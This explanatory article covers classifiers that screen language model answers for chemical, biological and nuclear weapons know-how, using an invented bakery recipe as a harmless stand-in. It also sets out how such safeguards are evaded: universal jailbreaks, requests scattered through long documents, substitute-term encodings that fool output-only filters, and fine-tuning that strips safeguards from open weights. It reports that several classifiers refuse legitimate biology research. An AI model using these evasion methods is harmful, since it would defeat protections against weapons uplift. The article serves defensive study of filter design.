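# Screening language model outputs for hazardous knowledge: how classifier filters work and how they fail

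## What an output filter is and what it is meant to stop

An output filter is a system that checks a language model's answer and can block, stop or redirect it before the user receives all of it. Companies that run large language models on their own servers, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), use these filters to keep a model from helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The filter is itself a machine learning model, often a smaller language model trained only to classify text as allowed or not allowed. The model whose answers it checks is called the guarded model.

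As a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, suppose a language model learned a bakery's secret bread recipe from its training data. The company running the model has to keep it from revealing the recipe while still letting people use it to talk about bread.

### From request to delivery

Suppose a user asks the model how the bakery makes its loaf. The message reaches the operator's servers, where an input classifier scores only the user's request. If the score is high enough, the system refuses and the guarded model generates nothing. Otherwise, the guarded model generates an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the output filter reads that answer. Some filters wait for the finished text, while a streaming classifier gives a new score as each token arrives, so the system can cut the answer off mid-sentence. The user sees whatever text passes the filter.

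*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic that screens both the user's messages and the model's output. OpenAI's system card for *ChatGPT Agent*, the safety document for a product that browses the web and operates software for its user, adds a third check, on the model's calls to outside tools. This check makes sense for an agent because it could act on hazardous instructions, for example by ordering materials, before it writes a final answer.

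Operators handle flagged answers differently. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes a simple approach: the system blocks the response and starts an automated review, and a human reviews the case when necessary. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes another approach, called fallback, which Anthropic uses for Claude Fable 5, a model it launched in June 2026. When an answer is flagged, the request goes to a weaker model, Opus 5, which answers instead. Opus 5 has less biological capability, so it has less to offer a malicious user.

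A filter can flag harmful text correctly and still fail to stop it from reaching the user. This happened during human testing organised by Sharma and colleagues, when one participant appeared to have beaten the whole system. The classifier had flagged the harmful text, but an implementation error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag, enough for a good part of a recipe.

### Why the model's own refusals are not enough

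Developers also train the guarded model itself to decline dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, classifies this refusal training as a model-level technique in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), because it changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A filter is a system-level technique, which works on the text going into and out of the model without changing the parameters.

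Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of a single model. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that keep it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

Refusals fail because people find jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. OpenAI writes that it does not "rely solely" on refusal training. In its tests, the ChatGPT Agent model on its own responded safely to about 88% of difficult prompts written by experienced red-teamers (people who try to defeat a safeguard in order to test it) with doctorates relevant to biosafety. OpenAI says its other safeguards have to catch the rest. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals alone failed far more often with an earlier model and a set of jailbreaks kept out of the classifiers' training. The model refused 14% of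 the attempts without classifiers and over 95% with them.

Refusals have improved since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a safe-response rate of 99.8% on its most severe class of biology prompts, up from 94.3% for the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still keeps the filter, and trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two do not fail on the same inputs. Two layers that each miss one attack in ten will together miss only one in a hundred if their misses are independent, but still one in ten if they miss the same attacks. Real layers presumably fall somewhere in between, since both learn from similar notions of what a dangerous text looks like.

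A good check on the request would stop the trouble earlier and with less computation, but a request can be disguised. A user can scatter the question about the bakery through a long, innocent document, so that no passage reads as a request for the recipe, and leave the guarded model to put the pieces together. The answer is harder to disguise because it must contain the recipe in some form that the user can recover. Checking the answer also avoids some unnecessary blocking, since a blunt question about the secret recipe may get an acceptable reply about bread in general.

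A classifier that reads only the answer can also be misled if the user has arranged for the model to use substitute terms, because the answer may make no sense without that arrangement. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that both kinds of attack worked against Anthropic's earlier system, which paired an input classifier with an output-only one. To counter them, the paper uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

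### Why the target is know-how

An output is hazardous because of what a reader can do with it, which has little to do with offensive language. Instructions for a weapon can be as dry and polite as any laboratory manual. Uplift is the added ability a person gains from the model beyond what other sources give. In its launch post for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic names internet search engines as an example of those other sources.

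Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that a language model can give uplift even though much biology is already in libraries and online. The internet is full of contradictory information, the paper says, and a web page cannot help a person whose procedure has just failed, whereas a capable model can pick out the reliable account and then troubleshoot. To test this, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and the participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes.

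The same essay offers little evidence, though, on whether models help people carry out a plan in the laboratory. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot with basic laboratory protocols and saw no uplift from Claude. The internet-only participants did surprisingly well, which may mean that unwritten laboratory skill is a lower barrier than many people suppose. But with only eight participants, the pilot could have detected hardly any effect. The case for filtering was therefore precautionary. Anthropic switched on its stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out the danger, though it had not established that the model needed them.

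Because the concern is know-how, the target is narrow. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports, from consultation with biosecurity experts, that the processes in question demand knowledge and skill, fail often, and usually contain one or more bottleneck steps. Most of the help a model could give would therefore come through repeated exchanges over a long time. Anthropic does not aim to stop single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of a well-known nerve agent, although its classifiers often block them. OpenAI reasons similarly about GPT-6 Astra, and worries more about persistent, tailored troubleshooting than about one bad answer getting past one layer. In the bakery example, the rival baker can read on the label that the loaf contains rye, but he still needs the fermentation schedule and someone to tell him why his dough keeps collapsing.

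### The conditions for uplift, and the universal jailbreak

Sharma and colleagues turn this picture into three conditions, all of which they think must hold before a model gives a non-expert significant uplift:

- **Reliable answers.** The person must be able to get accurate information consistently, because a non-expert usually cannot tell a correct scientific claim from a false one.
- **Coverage of most steps.** The model must help with the vast majority of the distinct questions on which the person needs guidance.
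- **Specific detail.** The answers must be highly detailed and correct, since general knowledge will not carry anyone through a technical procedure.

An output filter exists chiefly to prevent universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a method of prompting, possibly automated, that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain and draws out detailed, specific harmful answers. It in effect gives the user a model without safeguards. If the protected domain were a bread recipe, a method that got a rival baker only one oven temperature would not qualify. It would have to work for questions about the flour, the starter, the timing and the baking, and produce exact quantities each time.

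The conditions also explain why some successful attacks worry developers less than others. Disguising a request and its answer tends to make the guarded model less capable. On a set of very hard science questions, Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two disguises of the kind that attackers had used. A novice gains little from answers that are wrong half the time if they can't tell which ones are wrong. But one disguise impaired the model less than the other, and the researchers think it likely that attackers can find disguises that impair it less still.

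A more basic limitation is that the three conditions describe a novice. A trained biologist can check answers and discard bad ones, and may need help with only a single step, so perfect reliability and wide coverage don't matter much. OpenAI's threat model for ChatGPT Agent includes both cases. A filter could block every universal jailbreak and still let through the one paragraph a malicious expert lacked. How serious this is depends on how many such experts there are and whether they need a language model, and both are hard to determine.

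### Two kinds of error, and dual use

A filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless exchange that the filter flags. For example, the system might block an answer about why an apprentice's sourdough turned out flat. A false negative is a harmful exchange that the filter lets through, such as one that gives the bakery's recipe to the rival. An operator could eliminate false negatives by blocking all talk of bread, or false positives by blocking none of it, but any useful setting allows some of both.

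The middle ground is difficult because of dual use, the property of knowledge that serves both beneficial and harmful ends. A home baker, a student of food science, or the rival who has worked out everything else might ask how a long, cold fermentation changes the crust. All three could use the same words, and the filter has only the words to go on. Biology has many such questions. OpenAI's high-risk dual use category includes help with designing or modifying self-replicating biological agents, which OpenAI acknowledges vaccine and drug research may need. Developers therefore have to write rules for what to block, and some legitimate scientists will be blocked.

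For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI chose to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible and accepted that the system would sometimes block safe ones. Anthropic made a similar choice for biology in Fable 5. Anthropic also exempts some verified organisations from certain classifier actions, and OpenAI planned a programme in which approved users get detailed answers to dual-use questions but still no help with weapons. How much these choices affect ordinary users depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is harmful.

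The bakery example makes filtering look easier than it is, because the recipe is a single text and a program could compare each answer with it. Hazardous knowledge is scattered over many papers and can take any number of forms, so there is no one original to compare against, and developers train classifiers instead.

### Where the filter stops working

An output filter protects only a model that its operator hosts. The filter is a separate program between the model and the user, so anyone who holds the model's weights (its parameters, as a file) can run the model without it. Some developers publish their weights, and O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Ignorance* that anyone who downloads such a model can also modify it at will. They add that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo existing methods for making a model resist such changes.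 Theft would expose the weights in the same way as publication, so Anthropic's stricter protections include security for the weights as well as classifiers. A company's filter also gives no protection against models that others train. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that safeguards on proprietary models may become obsolete once other developers reach similar capabilities without such safeguards.

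The alternative to filtering outputs is to remove hazardous text from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without such text resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on it, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. Those models could still use dangerous information when a prompt or a search tool supplied it.

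## Lists of dangerous terms and topic classifiers

The simplest way to recognise a dangerous answer is to search it for terms on a list and block it if the number of matches reaches a threshold set by the operator. Suppose the bakery calls its secret loaf the Millstone. A filter with that one word on its list will block a news story about a lawsuit over the Millstone recipe, which would not help anyone bake the loaf, but pass an answer that gives the flour weights, fermentation schedule and oven temperatures without using the name. Developers can reduce these errors by adding synonyms, comparing the text with stored passages, or training a classifier on the whole subject.

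### Matching names and identifiers

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues built a list of terms to filter training data, and such a list works the same way on a model's answers. They had a language model read 15,231 papers on sensitive biology and extract scientific terms that rarely appear in general text. The model then checked that each term, taken alone, related to biological risk. The researchers also required that at least 40% of a term's occurrences across the sensitive papers and a set of general biology papers be in the sensitive ones. The final list had 6,178 terms, and any document containing two or more of them counted as suspicious.

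The list caught about 98% of the documents on its target subject (its recall). But only 58% of the documents it flagged were on that subject (its precision), and this fell to 44% when the test also included ordinary web pages. The low precision may come from terms that are too general, since a published sample of the list includes "bioinformatics" and the name of an enzyme that laboratories everywhere use to copy DNA.

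Developers usually have to prune a list by hand. *EGS* (2026), which describes a safety filter for educational chatbots, reports that "hate speech" received a high risk score even though students ask legitimate questions about how it differs from free speech. That list had 350 entries after expert review and feedback from use. The developers of a cybersecurity model dropped 17 of their initial 795 English keywords because they were too general, according to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025). Their list also missed text in other languages. They could exclude non-English prompts because they were only analysing a dataset, but a filter on live traffic can't do that.

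Synonyms matter especially in chemistry, where one substance can have a common name, a systematic name, a registry number and a text string that encodes its structure. A filter can use a chemical database to convert any of these to a single identifier, then compare that with the list. *ChemCrow* (2023) describes a chemistry assistant that compares a molecule's registry number with official lists of chemical weapons and their precursors, and stops work if it finds a match. SciGuard, the system in *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023), uses a public database to search names, synonyms, formulas and structure strings. *SynAsk* (2024) lists similar conversion tools, along with one that checks whether a molecule is controlled.

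In the bakery example, a synonym table would link "loaf number seven" and the product's barcode to the Millstone. It would still miss the recipe with no name attached, because there would be no term to look up.

### Comparing whole passages

A similarity filter does not need a name. It uses an embedding model, a program that converts a passage into a vector (a long list of numbers), so that passages about similar things get vectors pointing in similar directions. The operator first converts a collection of known hazardous passages. When an answer arrives, the filter converts it too and compares its vector u with each stored vector v, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

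similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common. The filter takes the highest value and acts if it exceeds a threshold. A reworded Millstone recipe would probably score high even without the name, but so would any other recipe for a slow-fermented rye loaf. Two bread recipes score as similar mostly because both are about bread, and the exact quantities that make one worth stealing may barely change the vector.

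Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried another measure of likeness in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They trained a language model further on harmful documents, then flagged any text that it predicted much better than the original model did. But of the six methods they tried, the two that scored best on their test documents were a language model that followed written rules and one that learned from labelled examples.

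A trained topic classifier also learns from labelled examples, in this case of texts that belong to a subject and texts that do not. In a common design, the classifier turns the text into a vector h and computes

score = σ(w · h + b)

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The output is an estimate of how likely the text is to belong to the subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on 198,184 documents, including papers on sensitive biology, general biology papers and web pages. Telling the first two apart is a much finer distinction than "biology or not". It is still a judgement about what a document is about, and a classifier trained in this way on the Millstone would probably catch the nameless recipe together with a food science lecture on the same technique.

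### Where the lists come from

Governments and international bodies kept lists of dangerous agents and chemicals long before language models existed, and filter developers borrow them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 countries have signed according to *ChemSafetyBench* (2024), has schedules of chemicals that member states must declare and open to inspection. The Australia Group, an association of governments, lists weapon precursors so that export officials know which shipments need a licence. The US Federal Select Agent Program lists the pathogens and toxins that a laboratory must register to hold. The World Health Organization names priority pathogens mainly to direct research towards them. These lists were designed to regulate materials and guide research, not to judge whether a passage of text would help someone make a weapon.

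A benchmark can have the same limitation. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three prompts, each set asking for the same protein-design work on three different targets. It assigns each target to a risk tier by fixed rules, using official classifications and a protein database's toxin label, and measures how well models' refusals follow the tiers. But a program could reproduce the tiers perfectly by looking up the targets in the same sources, without assessing the work requested. For example, one set asks for a protein that binds tightly to its target, which is a plausible first step towards a treatment when the target is a bacterial toxin.

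Question sets about hazardous knowledge are another source. An influential early one was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released in 2024 to measure what a model knew in areas close to weapons and to test methods for making the model forget it. O'Brien and colleagues describe the biology part as multiple-choice questions on knowledge that relates to biological threats but is harmless in itself. That part came with 24,453 papers for a model to forget and 66,360 general biology papers for it to retain. O'Brien and colleagues took their 6,178 terms from the papers to be forgotten, which are themselves only a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

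### A name marks a subject

All four methods are flawed because they use names or clusters of related words to identify a text's subject, while the danger lies in operational detail. They may treat a history of the Millstone and a working recipe for it alike because both have the same subject.

Developers can write the distinction into a classifier's instructions. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) includes a rule for a chemical weapons classifier that allows industrial, medical, historical and defensive chemistry as long as the conversation contains no attack guidance. However, a classifier may not follow its instructions. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), researchers told models to mark content as unsafe only if it explicitly gave actionable procedural detail, but some models still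 blocked requests that merely mentioned a harmful procedure. The paper presents these as selected examples, so they don't show how often the error happens.

### LatchBio's test of open classifiers

In August 2026 the French AI company Mistral released Shieldstral, a small classifier that takes its rules in plain language (*Introducing Shieldstral*, 2026). A few days later, LatchBio published *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, a test of Shieldstral and five other classifiers that anyone can download. LatchBio is a biology software company, so it presumably has a commercial interest in models that do not refuse biologists' work.

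The tasks came from *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark that LatchBio staff helped build. Fourteen subject experts wrote them. The legitimate tasks follow published research, while the harmful ones are fictional and conceal the hazard, typically in an attached data file. For instance, a request might ask for ordinary help with producing a protein, and only the sequence in the file reveals that it is a toxin. LatchBio pasted the files into the text of 40 legitimate and 33 harmful tasks, ran each classifier three times on every task and used the majority result. Two classifiers, Shieldstral and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, received a written biosecurity policy. The other four applied their own built-in categories.

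Llama Guard 4, from Meta, refused 22 of the 40 legitimate tasks. Qwen3Guard refused 14, and WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard refused 11 each. Llama Guard 4 also caught the most harmful tasks, 76% of the 33, while gpt-oss-safeguard missed 25 and Nvidia's Nemotron missed about nine in ten. Llama Guard 4 had the best overall accuracy, at 58%, but a filter that approved everything would have scored 55% on this mix of tasks.

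Shieldstral gives a score and lets the user set the threshold, but no threshold helped. At its strictest useful setting, it caught 24% of the harmful tasks and refused more than half of the legitimate ones. A randomly chosen harmful task had a 41% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen legitimate one, where guessing would give 50%.

The legitimate tasks refused most often all included a recognisable disease or hazard name. Five of the six classifiers refused a toolkit for engineering the *Salmonella* genome, and five refused a gene drive against malaria (a genetic change designed to spread through a mosquito population). Four refused a diagnostic test for Ebola. LatchBio suspects that the classifiers react to the names, and the reasons they gave are consistent with that. Qwen3Guard classified the gene drive as sexual content, and Llama Guard 4 classified the Ebola test as misuse of a code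 interpreter. Llama Guard 4 applied its weapons category 34 times to legitimate research and three times to harmful tasks.

The test's design partly explains this. The experts avoided obvious warning words when they wrote the harmful tasks, while the tasks taken from virology papers are full of them, so any classifier that relies on vocabulary would do badly. Real attackers may be less careful. The classifiers also had no tools for identifying a protein from its sequence, so their misses are weak evidence of how they would handle plainly written instructions. LatchBio tested them only on requests, and notes that only Llama Guard 4 explicitly lists biological weapons among its categories. Some of the published figures also conflict. The post gives Nemotron an overall score of about 28%, but the rates it reports for the two kinds of task work out to about 52%. The finding that classifiers refused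 legitimate work is more reliable because it does not depend on anything being hidden.

Commercial systems showed a similar pattern in the original benchmark. Wintermute and colleagues ran 16 combinations of model and agent software, and nearly all refused legitimate tasks more often than harmful ones. The providers' filters, not the models, produced most of the refusals. Wintermute and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the two refusal rates across the combinations, which they attribute to surface wording. That inference is weaker, since a stricter provider would refuse more of both kinds of task.

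### BioSafe-Guard

A classifier trained on biology can outperform a general-purpose one. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) built BioSafe-Guard, an input classifier based on a language model trained on biomedical papers. They then trained it on only 300 prompts requesting toxin designs and 300 requesting benign protein designs. It blocked 624 of 631 new toxin-design prompts (98.9%) and 3 of 300 new benign ones (1%). Llama Guard 3, a general-purpose classifier, blocked about 85% of the toxin prompts and 11.3% of the benign ones.

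It is less clear that BioSafe-Guard detects danger. The researchers made sure that the benign prompts contained no references to toxins, virulence factors or pathogens. A filter that reacted to any mention of a toxin would therefore have passed the benign half of the test, and the 1% false positive rate doesn't measure how often the filter would wrongly flag a scientist working on antivenom. Even the three false alarms involved proteins from a tick or from disease-causing bacteria, all of which have uses in research or medicine.

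A low error rate on such a test can be misleading, as another classifier in the same paper shows. The team trained a general language model on the same 600 prompts, and it blocked 97.5% of the toxin prompts and 0.7% of the benign ones. But when placed in front of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, it cut the model's score on a biology exam from 94.0% to 55.5%, presumably by blocking ordinary exam questions. BioSafe-Guard lowered the score on the same exam by less than one percentage point, so its biomedical training did help.

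BioSafe-Guard also seems to rely partly on vocabulary. The seven toxin prompts it missed lacked words such as "venom" and read like requests for ordinary proteins. When the researchers removed keywords from a sample of 50 toxin prompts, detection fell to 80%. A plain word list would presumably have done much worse, so the classifier has learned something about how people ask for toxins beyond the obvious terms. But it screens only the prompt, and the danger depends on the model's answer. Without a classifier, between zero and 50.7% of the 631 prompts yielded a plausible sequence predicted to be toxic, depending on which model answered. These are computer predictions that the team did not check in a laboratory. Recognising the type of request may still be enough for an operator who wants to refuse toxin design altogether.

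### What lists remain good for

A list of dangerous terms adds little to a good classifier. Chen and colleagues combined a list of hazardous names with their trained classifier and saw no consistent improvement, possibly because the classifier already caught most of the texts containing those names.

Lists are easy to audit, however. Anyone can read one and see exactly which term blocked an answer. The cybersecurity developers could find their 17 troublesome keywords and delete them, whereas a trained classifier's weights are harder to inspect. An operator can also add a newly worrying name in minutes, without collecting examples and retraining. Classifiers that take written rules, such as Shieldstral, share some of this advantage.

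A list is probably best used to decide which texts need a closer check. O'Brien and colleagues sent only documents with two or more listed terms to their trained classifier. About 90% of documents therefore skipped the classifier, and the whole filtering process took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. OpenAI's filter for ChatGPT Agent also starts with a quick check of the topic. A precision of 44% is tolerable in this role because a false alarm only leads to a second check.

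A miss is more serious than a false alarm, because the second check never sees what the first one passes. O'Brien and colleagues measured their 98% recall on documents whose writers had no reason to avoid the listed terms. Recall could be much lower against someone who avoids those terms to get past the filter.

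## Written rules and the training data made from them

Written rules can specify which statements about the Millstone loaf would help a rival bake it, while a list of terms can record only that the recipe is secret. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues call their rules a constitution, a plain-language document that describes the content a classifier should restrict and the content it should allow. A language model uses this document to write examples of both kinds of content, and the classifier learns from the examples. Once trained, the classifier does not look anything up in the constitution.

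### From rules to a classifier

The restricted half of the paper's chemical weapons constitution covers any conversation about acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponising a chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also covers ways around the controls on buying these chemicals. The rules still take the substances from an official list, but they add the activities that make a conversation dangerous. For the Millstone, the restricted categories might be the flour weights, the starter, the fermentation schedule and the baking.

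The permitted half has three groups of topics. The first is harmless chemistry, including the chemistry of baking and food fermentation. The second is harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as how to make a fake ID, which the researchers left outside this classifier's scope. The third is harmless requests on other subjects, such as study techniques and how to make a sandwich.

A language model then writes requests in all these categories, along with a harmful and a harmless answer to each. Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse. Even such a model sometimes refuses or wanders off topic, so a second language model looks for and removes accidental refusals. Otherwise the data might include a polite refusal to reveal the Millstone recipe with the label "harmful", and a classifier trained on enough of those would start blocking refusals.

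The next step is augmentation, which changes the form of an example but keeps its meaning and label. The researchers translated and paraphrased the examples, varied the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and applied known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination. The Millstone recipe is the same recipe when it is written in French or laid out as a table, but the classifier has to be trained on such versions to learn that. Classifiers trained with more kinds of transformation were generally harder to bypass.

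The researchers also generated examples through automated red-teaming. They gave the helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreaks and asked it to invent new attacks, some spread over several messages. This improved their first system, but they left it out of the second because the supposedly benign examples it produced were too close to the restricted categories to label reliably. They advise other developers to check that each generated attack gets a harmful answer from an unguarded model.

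The training set also needs ordinary text, because most chatbot users ask about neither weapons nor chemistry. Anthropic collected its harmless text from outside contractors and did not use customers' conversations.

The last step is fine-tuning, in which the developer trains an existing language model further on the labelled examples. A model without any safety training turned out to be the best starting point. A model already trained to refuse dangerous requests retains the standard of harm from that training, and may treat every discussion of explosives as forbidden when the constitution restricts only chemical weapons.

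### Why the permitted categories matter

The permitted categories spare harmless users some annoyance and also help the classifier catch attacks. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without examples from these categories, using the same pool of ordinary text for both, and found that including the examples improved robustness to attacks by over 40%.

An operator can tolerate only a limited number of false positives. If a classifier gives high scores to every discussion of sourdough, the operator has to raise the threshold until most of those discussions pass, and a disguised recipe with a middling score then passes too. If the classifier gives harmless sourdough talk low scores, the operator can set a lower threshold and catch the disguised recipe.

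Removing any one of the three permitted groups made the classifiers worse, with the largest effect on the output classifier. Part of the reason is that some entries apply the wording of the restricted categories to harmless subjects. The list of harmless topics outside chemistry, for example, includes "developing release systems for a computer program" and scaling up agricultural production. A classifier trained on these should be less likely to react to the phrase "release system" alone. The researchers could also reduce false positives after training by finding topics that the classifier wrongly blocked, adding them to the permitted rules and retraining.

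### Boundary examples and matched pairs

The most useful harmless examples are those that nearly break the rules. A boundary example is a harmless text that is close to restricted content in topic and vocabulary. A matched pair puts a boundary example beside its harmful counterpart, so that the two differ only in what they enable the reader to do. Suppose a user asks what gives the Millstone its sour taste. A training set could contain these two invented answers:

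- **Permitted:** "The Millstone gets its sourness from a rye starter and a long, cold fermentation. Rye dough ferments quickly, so the baker has to balance the amount of starter against time and temperature. Too long a fermentation leaves the crumb gummy, however hot the oven."
- **Restricted:** "The Millstone gets its sourness from a rye starter and a long, cold fermentation. Mix 600 g of rye flour with 150 g of starter and 480 g of water. Ferment the dough for 14 hours at 8 °C, then bake it for 55 minutes at 230 °C."

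A word list would treat the two answers alike, and a similarity filter would probably give them similar scores. To classify both correctly, a model has to respond to the quantities and steps. But numbers alone would be a poor clue, since a permitted answer could mention that the bakery sells 600 loaves a day, so a good training set would include pairs in which both answers contain numbers.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an input classifier from the company Astroware AI whose constitution includes these near-misses. For each harmful subcategory, the constitution lists the words it shares with legitimate uses and the legitimate uses that a classifier is most likely to confuse with it. For arson, the shared words include "accelerant" and the legitimate uses include fire investigation. The generator then writes a harmful request and a matching harmless one from the same entry. It also varies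 the form of the request and the depth of information, from an overview to technical detail. Of the 1,259,451 prompts in the finished corpus, 47.9% are boundary examples, 35.0% are harmful, and the rest are everyday requests.

### The HaloGuard 2.0 corpus

Sharma and colleagues withheld some details of their method for security reasons. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes the data behind an output filter more fully. The paper is the maker's own report on its product, and it covers harm in general, from fraud to self-harm. It uses the constitution from HaloGuard 1.0, which has 46 policies divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. Of the policies, 29 describe harmful content and 17 describe harmless content. Only three policies concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

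The first phase of training used 478,532 responses, of which 30.2% were unsafe. More than half of the responses came from the harmful part of the prompt collection, but a harmful request can receive a refusal or a safe explanation. The developers therefore labelled each response by its own content, not by the label of its request. For example, a history of the bakery is labelled safe even if the user asked for the Millstone recipe, and the recipe is labelled unsafe even if the user asked an innocent question about rye.

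Nearly all the unsafe responses in this corpus were harmful from the first word, so the resulting classifier mostly judged the request instead of the answer. For a second phase, the developers collected the classifier's mistakes and generated 106,043 new responses based on them, about half of them unsafe. Every safe response had an unsafe counterpart that answered the same prompt with similar vocabulary and length.

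An earlier attempt showed why the twins were necessary. The developers relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding matching unsafe responses. The false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 percentage points because the classifier started to treat whole topics as safe. The bakery's classifier could make the same mistake if the bakery added thousands of harmless Millstone articles to its training data but no recipes.

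After the second phase, the average F1 score on six public benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high. The improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar material, because some of the mistakes that guided the second phase came from those same benchmarks. The developers screened out copies and near-copies of the test items, but the new data still targeted the kinds of error that the tests measure.

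### Classifiers that read the policy when they run

A constitutional classifier learns its rules during training, so changing them usually means generating new data and training again. A policy-adaptive classifier takes the operator's written policy as input along with the text it judges. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Mistral's Shieldstral, both of which LatchBio tested, are of this type. A baking school could give one a policy that allows fermentation schedules, and the Millstone's owner could give the same model a policy that blocks them.

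Mistral's technical report, *Shieldstral* (2026), describes how this works. The operator writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this text reveal how to bake the Millstone?", and the model computes one number for the answer "yes" and another for "no". The safety score is

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

where z_yes and z_no are the two numbers. The score lies between 0 and 1, and by default the classifier flags anything above 0.5.

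It is hard to train a model for policies that nobody has written yet. Mistral used about 54.1 million examples, of which 45.2 million came from public text datasets with differing categories. Many of the examples pair one text with two questions. A passage that gives the Millstone's oven settings should get "yes" for a question about the recipe and "no" for a question about the bakery's finances. A classifier that only detects whether a passage is confidential would get one of them wrong. For another 4.4 million examples, a language model rewrote safe texts so that they broke one policy but not a closely related one.

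Shieldstral reached an F1 score of 91.3% on a test with a separate set of categories, but Mistral designed those categories to differ by type of harm rather than severity. In one test item, for example, the model must distinguish physical violence from kidnapping. Distinguishing a general account of a weapon from working instructions is a different skill. Shieldstral's poor result in LatchBio's test is consistent with a weakness in that skill, although in many of those tasks the danger was hidden in data files.

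Models that read a policy at the time of use seem to lose little accuracy on general moderation. In a comparison that Lenin and colleagues assembled from several developers' results, two such models, Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard, averaged 82.5 and 80.9 on six benchmarks where HaloGuard 2.0 scored 83.6. Both policy-adaptive models judge an answer only once it is finished, so they cannot stop it partway through.

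Fine-tuning did better in a narrower comparison by Sharma and colleagues. They gave a general-purpose model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, written instructions for detecting chemical weapons content. In some versions, it also reasoned before answering or was given 32 worked examples. A classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped more jailbreaks than any version of the prompted Sonnet, added fewer refusals and cost less to run. The examples improved Sonnet's results but made every check longer. The gap might be smaller for a model such as Shieldstral, which Mistral trained specifically to apply policies.

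Developers also fix the two designs differently. If attackers find that a fine-tuned classifier misses recipes written as poems, the developer can add such poems to the training data. Rewording the policy of a policy-adaptive classifier is quicker, but may not change the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning therefore looks like the better choice for a stable and dangerous domain that attracts determined attackers. Policy-adaptive classifiers suit operators whose rules change often or who can't afford to train their own classifier.

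### When the knowledge is secret

Someone has to write the rules and decide which examples break them. The examples can be useful without being accurate. The quantities in the restricted answer above are invented, but a classifier can still learn from that answer what a recipe looks like. However, only the Millstone's baker knows which step a rival is probably missing, and she has good reason not to tell the contractor who builds the filter.

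Nuclear weapons pose this problem in an extreme form because governments classify much of the relevant knowledge. In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators for separating worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level Anthropic's staff could access, and they used it to build a classifier. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the announcement on 21 August 2025.

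Testing required a similar compromise because NNSA could not disclose classified material and Anthropic did not want to hand over users' conversations. Anthropic generated test prompts from examples that NNSA supplied, ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the agency, which checked whether the scores matched the right labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process. The test set had more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

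The classifier detected 94.8% of the weapons-related prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Since every error was a missed weapons prompt, about 73% of the test prompts must have been weapons-related. If there were close to 300 prompts in total, only about 80 were harmless. The absence of false positives is encouraging, but 80 prompts are too few to show that they are very rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless nuclear conversations would still have roughly a one-in-eleven chance of making no errors on 80 of them.

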